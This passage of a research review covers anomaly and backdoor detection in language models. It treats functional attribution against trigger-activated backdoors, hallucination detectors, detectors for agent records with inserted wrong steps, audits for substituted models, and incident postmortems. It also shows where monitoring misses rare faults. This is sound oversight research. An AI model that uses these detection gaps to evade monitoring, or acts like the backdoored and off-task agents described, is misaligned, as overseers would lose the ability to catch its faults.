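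The modular addition result on Mistral is also suspicious because the detectors separated the two groups almost perfectly even though the model had not learned the faulty rule. They were probably responding to something else, perhaps an internal difference between the two kinds of name. A real fault may not come with a signal that is so easy to detect.

Trying several detectors gave little extra protection, because those based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was only 0.60 between Mahalanobis distance and a detector that estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer, but simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve detection. Rephrasing the question and measuring how much the answer changed was no better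 than chance on Mistral, with an average AUROC of 0.506.

### Functional attribution

Detectors that rely on activations can miss anomalies built to look normal internally. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead measure how well trusted examples explain an output. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the network, small changes to the weights should affect both similarly. For example, the model's labels for two photographs of aeroplanes may both depend on a part that recognises wings, so damaging that part makes the model less sure of both. Its confidence would change differently for a photograph that it labels "aeroplane" because of a hidden trigger pattern.

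The method has the following steps:

1. Make many small random changes to the model's weights, keeping them close to the originals and using trusted data to preserve normal performance.
2. After each change, measure how improbable the altered model finds the original answer to each trusted example and to each prompt under examination.
3. For every pair of a trusted example and an examined output, calculate the correlation between the two series of measurements.
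4. Average these correlations for each examined output, and flag the outputs with the lowest averages.

The tests on language models used backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model and set off by a trigger. Each backdoored model replied to triggered prompts with the same hostile sentence. In one version, the trigger was a tag in the prompt. In another, it was a short biography that identified the user as a software engineer. The table compares the AUROC of functional attribution with that of the best of four detectors that use activations.

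| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Functional attribution helped most with the biographies, where the model had to infer the user's job. But every abnormal answer was the same short, hostile sentence, so the low correlations may partly reflect the unusual answer and not the mechanism behind it. Anyone reading the outputs could also have spotted that sentence without a detector.

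Keenan and colleagues' test on a quirky addition model avoided this problem because both names led to answers of "true" or "false". The detector's AUROC was 1.000. This test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' version because it used only the names Alice and Bob and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The detector also had access to the whole unlabeled test set.

The method needs examples for which people trust both the model's answers and its internal processing, but some of these may be anomalous without anyone knowing. Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of this contamination on a backdoored image classifier. With a clean trusted set, the AUROC was 0.984. It fell to 0.979 when 1% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, and to 0.931 when 5% did. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect, even at 5%. Keenan and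 colleagues did not run this test on language models.

Functional attribution is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 26 seconds per example with Llama 3.1 8B, so examining 10,000 outputs would take about three days. On the smaller Gemma model, it took 12 seconds per example, while the detectors based on activations took about a tenth of a second. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and applying functional attribution only to the outputs it flags. The combined system would miss any anomaly that the faster detector missed.

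### False statements in unlabeled answers

Nobody has to plant false statements in a language model, because models make them anyway. For a test, researchers can label the statements by comparing them with reference answers. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, were early to use unlabeled answers to detect false ones. They assume the usual mixture model, with true answers as the normal ones, but their method has no reference sample:

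1. Record the model's activations at the end of each unlabeled answer, and subtract the average.
2. Find the few directions in which the answers vary most.
3. Score each answer by how far it lies from the average along those directions.
4. Treat the answers above a threshold as false and the rest as true, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

If the answers vary most by topic or length, the directions will be unrelated to whether the answers are true. To guard against this, HaloScope uses 100 labelled question-and-answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold.

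On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786 with Llama 2 7B. The next-best method scored 0.680, and a classifier trained with a label for every answer scored 0.810. The advantage was smaller on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, where HaloScope scored 0.774 and a method that compares several answers to the same question scored 0.760. Du and colleagues also used the directions found on TriviaQA to train a detector for TruthfulQA, which scored 0.763. They warn that accuracy still falls when the unlabeled data differ drastically from the test data. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) criticises HaloScope for relying on unlabeled data from the same distribution.

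HaloScope did less well on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.706 on TruthfulQA, slightly below the 0.714 of perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable an answer is under the model. Park, Du and colleagues (2025) report this result in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, where they also present a successor that uses 32 or 64 labelled answers. Their method learns a vector that separates true from false answers when added to the model's activations. It then assigns provisional labels to the unlabelled answers, adds the 128 most confidently labelled ones to the training set and trains again. The next table shows AUROC before and after this second step.

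| Questions | HaloScope | Successor, labelled answers only | Successor, with unlabeled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.706 | 0.809 | 0.842 |
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.808 | 0.840 |
| SciQ | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| NQ Open (search queries) | 0.627 | 0.712 | 0.761 |

The unlabelled answers improved AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05, but a few dozen labelled answers alone were enough to beat HaloScope on every set. Labels would be much harder to use for a rare fault. Park and colleagues estimate the proportion of false answers in the unlabelled data from the proportion among the labelled examples. If only 1% of answers were abnormal, a random sample of 32 would contain no abnormal answers about 72% of the time.

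Some later comparisons train HaloScope with labels, so they don't measure what it can learn without them. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements, uses labelled answers to choose the directions. *SpanUQ* (2026), which scores individual passages within an answer, trained its version of HaloScope on about 17,000 answers. That version had an average AUROC of 0.820, 0.111 below SpanUQ's own method. The label-free method in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) had a higher average accuracy than the other label-free methods it was compared with on each of three collections of statements.

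### Detection from text alone

Someone who uses a model through a company's service usually can't see its activations and has to work with the text. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, tested how well text embeddings reveal anomalies in human-written text. They trained baseline-only detectors on one kind of text and mixed other kinds into the test set. The table gives the best embedding's AUROC on each collection, averaged over ten detectors.

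| Normal texts | Anomalies | Anomalous share | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of encyclopedia entry (five versions) | Four other types | 44% | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| News about company earnings and takeovers | Other news | 45% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 29% | 0.91 |
| Newsgroup posts on 19 topics | Items for sale | 12% | 0.72 |
| Abstracts of psychology papers | Abstracts from other sciences | 31% | 0.67 |
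| Favourable film reviews | Unfavourable film reviews | 62.5% | 0.56 |

Embeddings often separate texts on different subjects, but they were little better than chance at separating favourable from unfavourable film reviews. An AI model that stayed on topic but began to give bad advice might be just as hard to detect.

The detectors may have failed on the reviews because they never used the unlabeled texts, rather than because the reviews lack a usable signal. Garg and colleagues' network, which did learn from an unlabeled mixture, accurately estimated the share of unfavourable IMDb reviews, although half of that mixture was unfavourable.

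Detection depended heavily on the choice of embedding. On the text messages, average AUROC was 0.58 with one of OpenAI's embedding models and 0.91 with the best version of Llama 2. An analyst with no examples of the anomaly has no direct way to tell which embedding will reveal it. When both used embeddings from large language models, detectors based on neural networks were no better than simple ones, such as those that measure the distance to the nearest normal texts.

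### Records of agents' actions

A record of an AI agent's actions on a multi-step task may contain only one bad step. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested detectors on 1,000 normal records and 836 abnormal ones, which GPT-5 made by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal records. In one example, an agent handling a phone customer's requests also searches for new apps to download.

Three standard detectors used the average embedding of all the steps in a record, which dilutes the effect of a single bad step. Their F1 scores were 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. F1 combines precision with recall, the fraction of abnormal records that the detector flags. Two of the three detectors did worse than flagging every record, which would give an F1 of about 0.63 in this test. The precision and recall of the worst, an isolation forest, imply that it flagged about 78% of the normal records and only 70%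 of the abnormal ones.

Advani's own detector reads the steps in order. During training, it learns to match each task with its own record rather than another task's, and to reconstruct normal sequences of steps. It had a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.92. Given the numbers of records in the test, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 5%. If only 1% of 10,000 records were abnormal, the detector would catch 91 of them and wrongly flag about 480 normal ones, so its precision would drop from 94% to about 16%.

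The detector also flagged 86% of 3,802 records from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure records from systems with several agents. Neither collection included normal records, so these results don't measure false alarms. The detector made errors more often on long records, partly because it reconstructed long sequences poorly even when they were valid. If users gave an agent longer tasks, false alarms would probably increase even if the agent's behaviour stayed normal.

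In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a supervised approach. They altered a step in each of about 32,000 good records, had a language model continue from the error, and trained a detector on the results and the original records. The detector also has to identify the first wrong step, so that the agent can go back and try again. The method depends on labelled anomalies, which here made up half the records and included failed tasks, unnecessary steps and agents that carried on when they should have stopped.

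### From a balanced test to a 1% minority

The number of false alarms per anomaly depends on the share of outputs that are anomalous, but AUROC does not. The following calculation assumes that normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width and that 100 of 10,000 outputs are anomalous. The first two AUROC values are the averages for Mahalanobis distance on Llama and Mistral. The third is the average for quantum entropy on Mistral, and the last is the result for functional attribution on the software-engineer backdoor.

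| AUROC | Anomalies caught at a 5% false positive rate | Flags that are false | Anomalies caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.741 | 23 | 96% | 1 or 2 | 87% |
| 0.816 | 36 | 93% | 3 or 4 | 74% |
| 0.936 | 69 | 88% | 17 | 36% |
| 0.982 | 91 | 85% | 45 | 18% |

Even the weaker detectors could help show that anomalies are present. An analyst who counts flags at a 5% false positive rate would need about 21,000 outputs in each sample for 90% power with an AUROC of 0.936, and about 250,000 with an AUROC of 0.741. These figures hold only if normal behaviour is the same in both samples. It differed in Johnston and colleagues' tests because the trusted questions were easy and the test questions were hard.

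Real scores may not follow bell curves, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently when anomalies are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are anomalous, and two detectors each have an AUROC of 0.98. The first scores 98 of the anomalies above every normal output and the remaining two below every normal output, so it can catch 98 anomalies without a false alarm. The second scores 2% of the normal outputs above every anomaly and the rest below every anomaly, so it would flag 198 normal outputs before it reached the first anomaly.

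Some detectors, such as quantum entropy, learn from the unlabeled outputs, and a balanced test can't show how much their AUROC would fall if only 1% of those outputs were abnormal.

Small tests also leave the false positive rate uncertain. Keenan and colleagues used 313 normal prompts for each language model. Even if a detector flagged none of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate would be almost 1%. If 1% of outputs were anomalous, a detector with that rate would raise about one false alarm for every anomaly, even if it caught them all. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 normal outputs with no false alarms.

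## Tests of model services in which a known share of answers is replaced

Many companies sell access to the same openly published language models. A company can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model, and researchers have developed tests to detect this. In some experiments, they replace a chosen fraction of a service's answers with another model's answers and measure how often a test detects the change. This closely matches the mixture model, with answers from the advertised model following the baseline distribution P0, answers from the substitute following P1, and the fraction replaced serving as the anomalous share π. The auditor isn't told which answers were replaced, and a replaced answer usually looks ordinary.

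An auditor with a copy of the advertised model can run it on the same prompts, so a change in what users ask cannot cause a false alarm. The auditor can also generate as many reference outputs as needed. Detecting replaced answers is in one respect easier than searching for unknown misbehaviour, because the experiments usually replace answers at random across all prompts, while a fault may appear only with certain prompts.

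### The kernel test

Gao and colleagues measure the distance between the kernel means of the two samples. Their test, Model Equality Testing, has the following steps:

1. Send the same prompts to the service and to the reference model, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Average these counts separately for pairs from the reference model, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs with one answer from each.
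4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the result each time. Report a difference if no more than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the original.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 11. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both samples came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

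In the main simulations, every answer from the service came from an altered version of the model. Some versions were quantized, meaning they stored the model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. With 25 prompts and 250 answers per sample, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Its power was much lower for the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. When a different model supplied all the answers, the power was 100%, except for some pairs within the Llama family. It was 75% for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example.

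If the service replaces only a fraction π of its answers, the distance between the kernel means shrinks in proportion to π. The test uses the square of this distance, which shrinks in proportion to π². In the example, replacing 10% of the answers instead of all of them would reduce the expected result from 4 to 0.04, and the test would need about 100 times as many answers to make up for this.

Gao and colleagues also tested 31 live endpoints (each one company's version of one model) in summer 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Because 16-bit weights are widely accepted, an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit model. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The answers from Perplexity's version were also less varied, and three continuations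 of the same passage all named the same publisher and year.

A failed test does not show whether a company altered all of its answers or only some. Percy Liang, one of the test's designers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that Together AI did not know about the work before its release.

### Mixed answers and honest differences

The kernel test loses power quickly when a service replaces only some of its answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test's power was about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. At that share, the squared distance the test measures is 4% of its value under full replacement.

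With smaller models, the power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, even when the 8-bit version supplied every answer. These values are much lower than Gao and colleagues' median, although both groups used short continuations of Wikipedia passages.

Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise individual answers from quantized models, using 10,000 answers from each version. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time on balanced tests, no better than guessing.

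Honest services running the same model can also give different answers. Cai and colleagues asked several services to choose the most probable token at every step, which should make the output repeatable. Over 100 questions, the services' answers never exactly matched those from local copies of the same models. The likely causes are different software and small numerical differences between computers. A test sensitive enough to detect quantization may therefore flag an honest service too.

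### The rank-based uniformity test

The kernel test needs several answers to each prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one from the service, so 100 requests can cover 100 different prompts. Their test has the following steps:

1. For each prompt, collect one answer from the service and 100 from the reference model.
2. For each token in an answer, find its place in the reference model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least probable. Average the logarithms of these places to get the answer's score.
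3. Calculate the fraction of the 100 reference answers that score below the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Check whether these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the prompts, using a standard measure of unevenness (the Cramér–von Mises test).

If the service's answer scores higher than 93 of the 100 reference answers, its fraction is 0.93. When the service uses the reference model with the same settings, every fraction is about equally likely. A different model tends to produce too many high or too many low fractions.

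Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replaced answers from 0% to 100% and averaged the power over this range. The table compares their test with the kernel test at 100 requests each.

| Replacement | Rank test, average power | Kernel test, average power |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4-bit Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit versions of the same models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
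| Same model with a hidden prompt that weakens its safeguards | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Average power over all shares is a poor guide to power at small shares. A test that did no better than chance below a share of 12% and always succeeded above it would have an average power of 0.89, similar to the best results in the table. A test of the same kind with an average power of 0.39 would have its cut-off at 64%. At a share of 1%, 100 requests would return one replaced answer on average, and would return none 37% of the time.

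Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the actual distribution of the fractions and an even one. The number therefore grows as 1/π², as in the general sample-size results.

The two tests disagreed about one live service, which ran Mistral 7B. The kernel test flagged it in every trial and the rank test in 19% of trials. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and made the texts appear not to match. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the kernel test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

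### API-TAIL

An honest company may also choose its own settings for a model. The most important is temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Others discourage repetition or add standing instructions to every prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, observed that such settings tend to shift all the answers together, while partial replacement adds a few answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. Their method therefore removes the common shift and counts the extreme answers that remain:

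1. Run the advertised model over each answer and add up the surprisal of its tokens. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so improbable tokens have high surprisal.
2. Subtract the total surprisal that the model would expect and divide by its standard deviation. This gives the answer's score, z.
3. Repeat the calculation at different temperatures, and choose the one at which the scores of all the answers add up to approximately zero.
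4. Count the answers with z above 3.
5. Flag the service if the count exceeds a threshold obtained from honest settings.

For example, if an answer has a total surprisal of 38, and the expected total under the model is 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the answer's score is (38 − 20)/5 = 3.6, and it counts as extreme.

To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For each combination, they found the number of extreme answers that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these numbers as the threshold. For 200 requests, the threshold was between 5 and 8.

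The experiments covered two advertised models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Mei and colleagues collected almost 144,000 real answers from 26 ordinary honest endpoints and six substitute models. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and a fixed temperature, while long answers had up to 400 tokens and used each provider's default settings. To simulate an audit with a 10% share of substituted answers, they took each answer from the substitute with 10% probability and otherwise from a local copy of the advertised model.

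No honest endpoint among the 26 had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. The table gives the power for some of the 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and answer length.

| Advertised model, answers | Substitute | 5% replaced, 200 requests | 10%, 200 | 25%, 200 | 10%, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | Previous Qwen release, outside provider | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
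| Qwen, long | Previous Qwen release, outside provider | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, long | Previous Qwen release, developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, short | Related Gemma model | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, long | Related Gemma model | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 10% of answers replaced and 400 requests, the power was at least 0.70 in 14 of the 16 combinations and at least 0.96 in 12. This is strong evidence that a few hundred requests can reveal that a small share of answers has been replaced, at least when the substitute writes differently enough from the advertised model.

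The main exception was the previous Qwen release on its developer's platform. With long answers, the power never exceeded 0.07, even with 25% of the answers replaced and 400 requests. The same release from an outside provider was much easier to detect, so how a company runs the substitute also matters. More requests may not help in such cases, because the threshold has to allow for the honest settings that produce the largest number of extreme answers. If a replaced minority adds fewer extreme answers than that allowance, the count will stay below the threshold however many answers the auditor collects.

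Shares near 1% would also be difficult to detect. With 200 requests, the audit would receive two replaced answers on average, but it flags a service only if at least six answers are extreme. It would usually miss the replacement even if every replaced answer had a very high score.

The results depended on allowing for honest settings. Without the temperature adjustment, the threshold had to be so high that power fell to zero in three of the four main tests. When Mei and colleagues left out the settings that discourage repetition, the audit wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time with short answers. The method still fails for settings outside its list. One endpoint openly added its own standing instructions, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time with short answers and 99% with long ones.

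Mei and colleagues also adapted the kernel and rank tests to the same list of honest settings. With 200 requests and short answers, neither test ever detected the main substitutes when 10% of answers were replaced. The comparison puts these tests at some disadvantage, because they were designed for services whose settings the auditor knows. However, auditors often don't know a live service's settings.

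### Simple choices instead of free text

*API-TAIL* requires the advertised model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their main models. Another test from October 2026 needs only the text of answers from a trusted source. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Different models pick some options more often than others do, so the frequencies of their choices act as a fingerprint.

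The auditor first collects 1,000 reference answers to each of five such questions, then asks the service each question 50 times. The auditor compares the answer frequencies for each question with a chi-squared test, then combines the five p-values, giving most weight to the smallest. The test clearly separated honest service from the 240 possible cases in which one of the 16 models completely replaced another. For the four advertised models that Miao and colleagues studied in more detail, over 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct, and an audit of 250 requests cost less than five cents.

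These detection results are for full replacement, which is much easier to detect than replacement of a small share. Suppose the advertised model chooses the number 7 in 60% of its answers and the substitute does so in 20%. In 50 answers, the advertised model would choose 7 about 30 times and the substitute about 10 times, an obvious difference. If the service replaced only 10% of its answers, the expected count would fall from 30 to 28, which is less than the standard deviation of about 3.5.

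The method can also estimate the share replaced from the fingerprints. For each candidate substitute, it calculates the frequencies expected at every possible share, then chooses the candidate and share that best fit the service's answers. In simulations where half the answers were replaced, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. With 2,500 requests, it was below 2 points at every share shown. Like Liang and colleagues' estimate for peer reviews, this method needs samples from P1, in this case answers from the actual substitute.

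Miao and colleagues found that harmless changes of settings frequently caused failed audits even when the advertised model was still in use. After small changes, such as a neutral instruction or a shorter limit on answer length, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of its audits, but some other models often failed. After moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, DeepSeek's Flash model passed at most 1%. Unlike *API-TAIL*, the test has no threshold that allows for a range of honest settings.

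### Accumulating evidence by betting

The tests above use a fixed number of requests. An auditor who keeps adding requests until one of these tests gives a significant result will have a higher false alarm rate than intended. The toxicity test of Richter and colleagues avoids this problem by treating an audit as a series of bets that the model has changed.

The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. For each new prompt, both the baseline model and the current model give an answer, and a scoring program rates each answer's toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each rating into a number φ between −1/2 and 1/2. It learns to give high numbers to ratings typical of the baseline model and low numbers to ratings typical of the current one. The auditor's wealth is then multiplied by

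1 + φ(baseline rating) − φ(current rating).

If the two models have the same distribution of ratings, this factor averages 1, so no betting strategy can make money on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the auditor can check after every prompt and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 5%. If the wealth grew by 3% per prompt, it would reach 20 after about 100 prompts.

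To allow a small change, the auditor also divides each factor by exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance. The wealth then tends to grow only if the distance between the two distributions exceeds ε. Richter and colleagues define this distance as the largest difference in average φ that any of the available networks could achieve.

They tested the method on versions of three models that they had fine-tuned to remove safety training. With the tolerance set at zero and up to 2,000 prompts, it detected even the versions of Llama 3 8B closest to the original in almost 80% of trials. They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, which made it somewhat more toxic. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the original model's sampling settings. With 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five versions every time.

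In a translation test, a multilingual model raised the average score on a standard quality measure from 0.17 to 0.30. The method detected this increase in nearly every trial after 100 examples, with a tolerance that allowed for the effect of adding examples to the prompt.

A test with a tolerance can miss rare faults, however severe they are. Because φ always lies between −1/2 and 1/2, a fault that affects a share π of the answers can change the average of φ by at most π. Any fault that affects less than 0.38% of answers therefore falls within a tolerance of 0.0038, and any fault that affects less than 7.6% falls within 0.076, the largest tolerance in the toxicity experiments.

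Even with no tolerance, a rare fault takes many prompts to detect. The wealth can at most double with each prompt, so reaching 20 takes at least five anomalies, or about 500 prompts if 1% of answers are anomalous. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors.

### Describing the difference in words

A significant result doesn't explain how two models differ. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use language models to write descriptions of the differences and then test whether the descriptions are useful:

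1. Group prompts by topic, and collect answers to them from both models.
2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
3. Give the description to another language model, along with answers to prompts that the first one did not see. It scores how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other, without knowing which model wrote it.
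4. Keep the descriptions whose scores separate the two models significantly, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate to 5%.

Pope and colleagues tested the method on known differences by instructing one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personalities, such as a particular attitude or interest. They ran the method four times for each personality, and in every run at least one validated description identified it. On average, 65% of the groups of prompts led to a matching description, even though none of these groups was about the personality.

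They then examined three real changes to models. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed validation.

| Change | Prompts about personality and values | Text-completion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 |
| Editing ten facts in the model's weights | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 |

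Some of the side effects would have been hard to predict. After the factual edits, one of which concerned the capital of Albania, the model often drifted into the politics of Albania or the Soviet Union. The model that had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter showed no differences on personality questions but left other factual texts incomplete more often, which an auditor who used only the personality questions would have missed.

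The method suits changes that affect many answers. If 1% of answers were abnormal, a sample of 20 would contain none of them 82% of the time. Validation would also be difficult, because the other 99% of answers would look the same for both models. Even a description that identified every abnormal answer perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.505. The descriptions that passed validation in these case studies all had AUROCs of about 0.57 or more. A perfect description would reach 0.57 only if at least 14% of answers were abnormal. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare failures.

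### From a difference to individual answers

These tests mostly assess a whole collection of answers, and a positive result does not show which answers caused it. *API-TAIL* comes closest to identifying individual answers, because it gives each one a score. But Mei and colleagues measured how often the audit flags a service. An answer with a high score may still be genuine.

An auditor who can run the advertised model could convert such scores into conformal p-values and limit the false discovery rate. The auditor could easily generate the large set of calibration answers needed to detect rare anomalies. However, the limit on the false discovery rate would hold only if the auditor generated these answers with the same settings as the service.

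## Observations of deployed systems

In the replacement experiments, researchers chose the share of abnormal answers. With a deployed system, people learn what actually happened later, if at all, from a company's own investigation, a public log of changes or the date a text was written. One of the few well-documented cases is a fault that at first affected about 0.8% of requests and lasted a month.

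### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published on 17 September 2025, describes three faults that made some of its Claude models' answers worse. One began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and had installed the correction on every platform by 18 September.

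The misrouting was "sticky": once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up requests probably went there too, so some users had many bad answers and others had none. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted depended on where people bought access. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, where an auditor would have needed to send at least 250,000 requests, on average, to receive one misrouted answer.

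Two other faults began in late August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. An update exposed an error in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The error sometimes disrupted the step that finds the most probable next tokens, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

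#### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried them on small groups first. Anthropic said its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

A benchmark score is a poor feature for detecting a small share of faulty outputs. Suppose the correct servers answer 80% of questions correctly and the wrong ones answer 70% correctly. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the expected score falls from 80% to 79.92%. With 1,000 questions, the score varies by chance by about 1.3 percentage points, roughly 16 times the expected drop. Even if 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the expected drop is only 1.6 points. To detect the 0.08-point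 drop with 90% power, Anthropic would have needed about two million questions, even if it had known the normal score exactly.

Users noticed the faults first. Their early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, but by late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. Each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. In *Model output quality* (2025), its running log of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults.

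#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of its system from broken ones. It also said it would run evaluations continuously on the servers that answer users' requests, because a test on separate servers cannot detect misrouting. It promised better tools for tracing the problems behind complaints without compromising privacy.

It also began testing for unexpected characters before each release. These are a much better feature to check than a benchmark score, because normal English answers almost never contain Thai characters, for example. If a fault put Thai characters in 1% of English answers, a sample of 300 answers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer.

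Some engineers thought that more evaluations were the wrong priority. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which are automatic checks of individual pieces of code. A unit test could compare the faulty step's tokens with the correct ones, without any statistics. But the compiler error appeared only under certain conditions, such as particular batch sizes, which the test would have had to reproduce.

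#### A similar episode in 2026

Claude Code users again complained of worse answers in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that affected different groups of users at different times. As before, the company's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and user reports led to the corrections.

One of the changes had a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. After such a break, the system deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. A test that starts a new session for every question never triggers this bug, however many questions it contains.

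In another, deliberate change, Anthropic had reduced the default amount of reasoning because its tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and the company reversed the decision.

### Tracking 189 live endpoints

People outside a company can also watch a service for changes. Chauvin and colleagues used their log-probability method to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. They sent the prompt "x" to each endpoint every hour and applied the following rule:

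1. Take 24 consecutive hourly responses and the 24 that follow them.
2. Average each token's log probability within each group. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest log probability in that response.
3. Calculate the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
4. Report a change if the result is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average, calculated over 100 values.

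A result of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The rule is strict because the log probabilities vary even when the model stays the same, depending on which other requests the server is processing and which machine handles the request. Chauvin and colleagues also had no record of true changes that they could use to tune a more sensitive rule.

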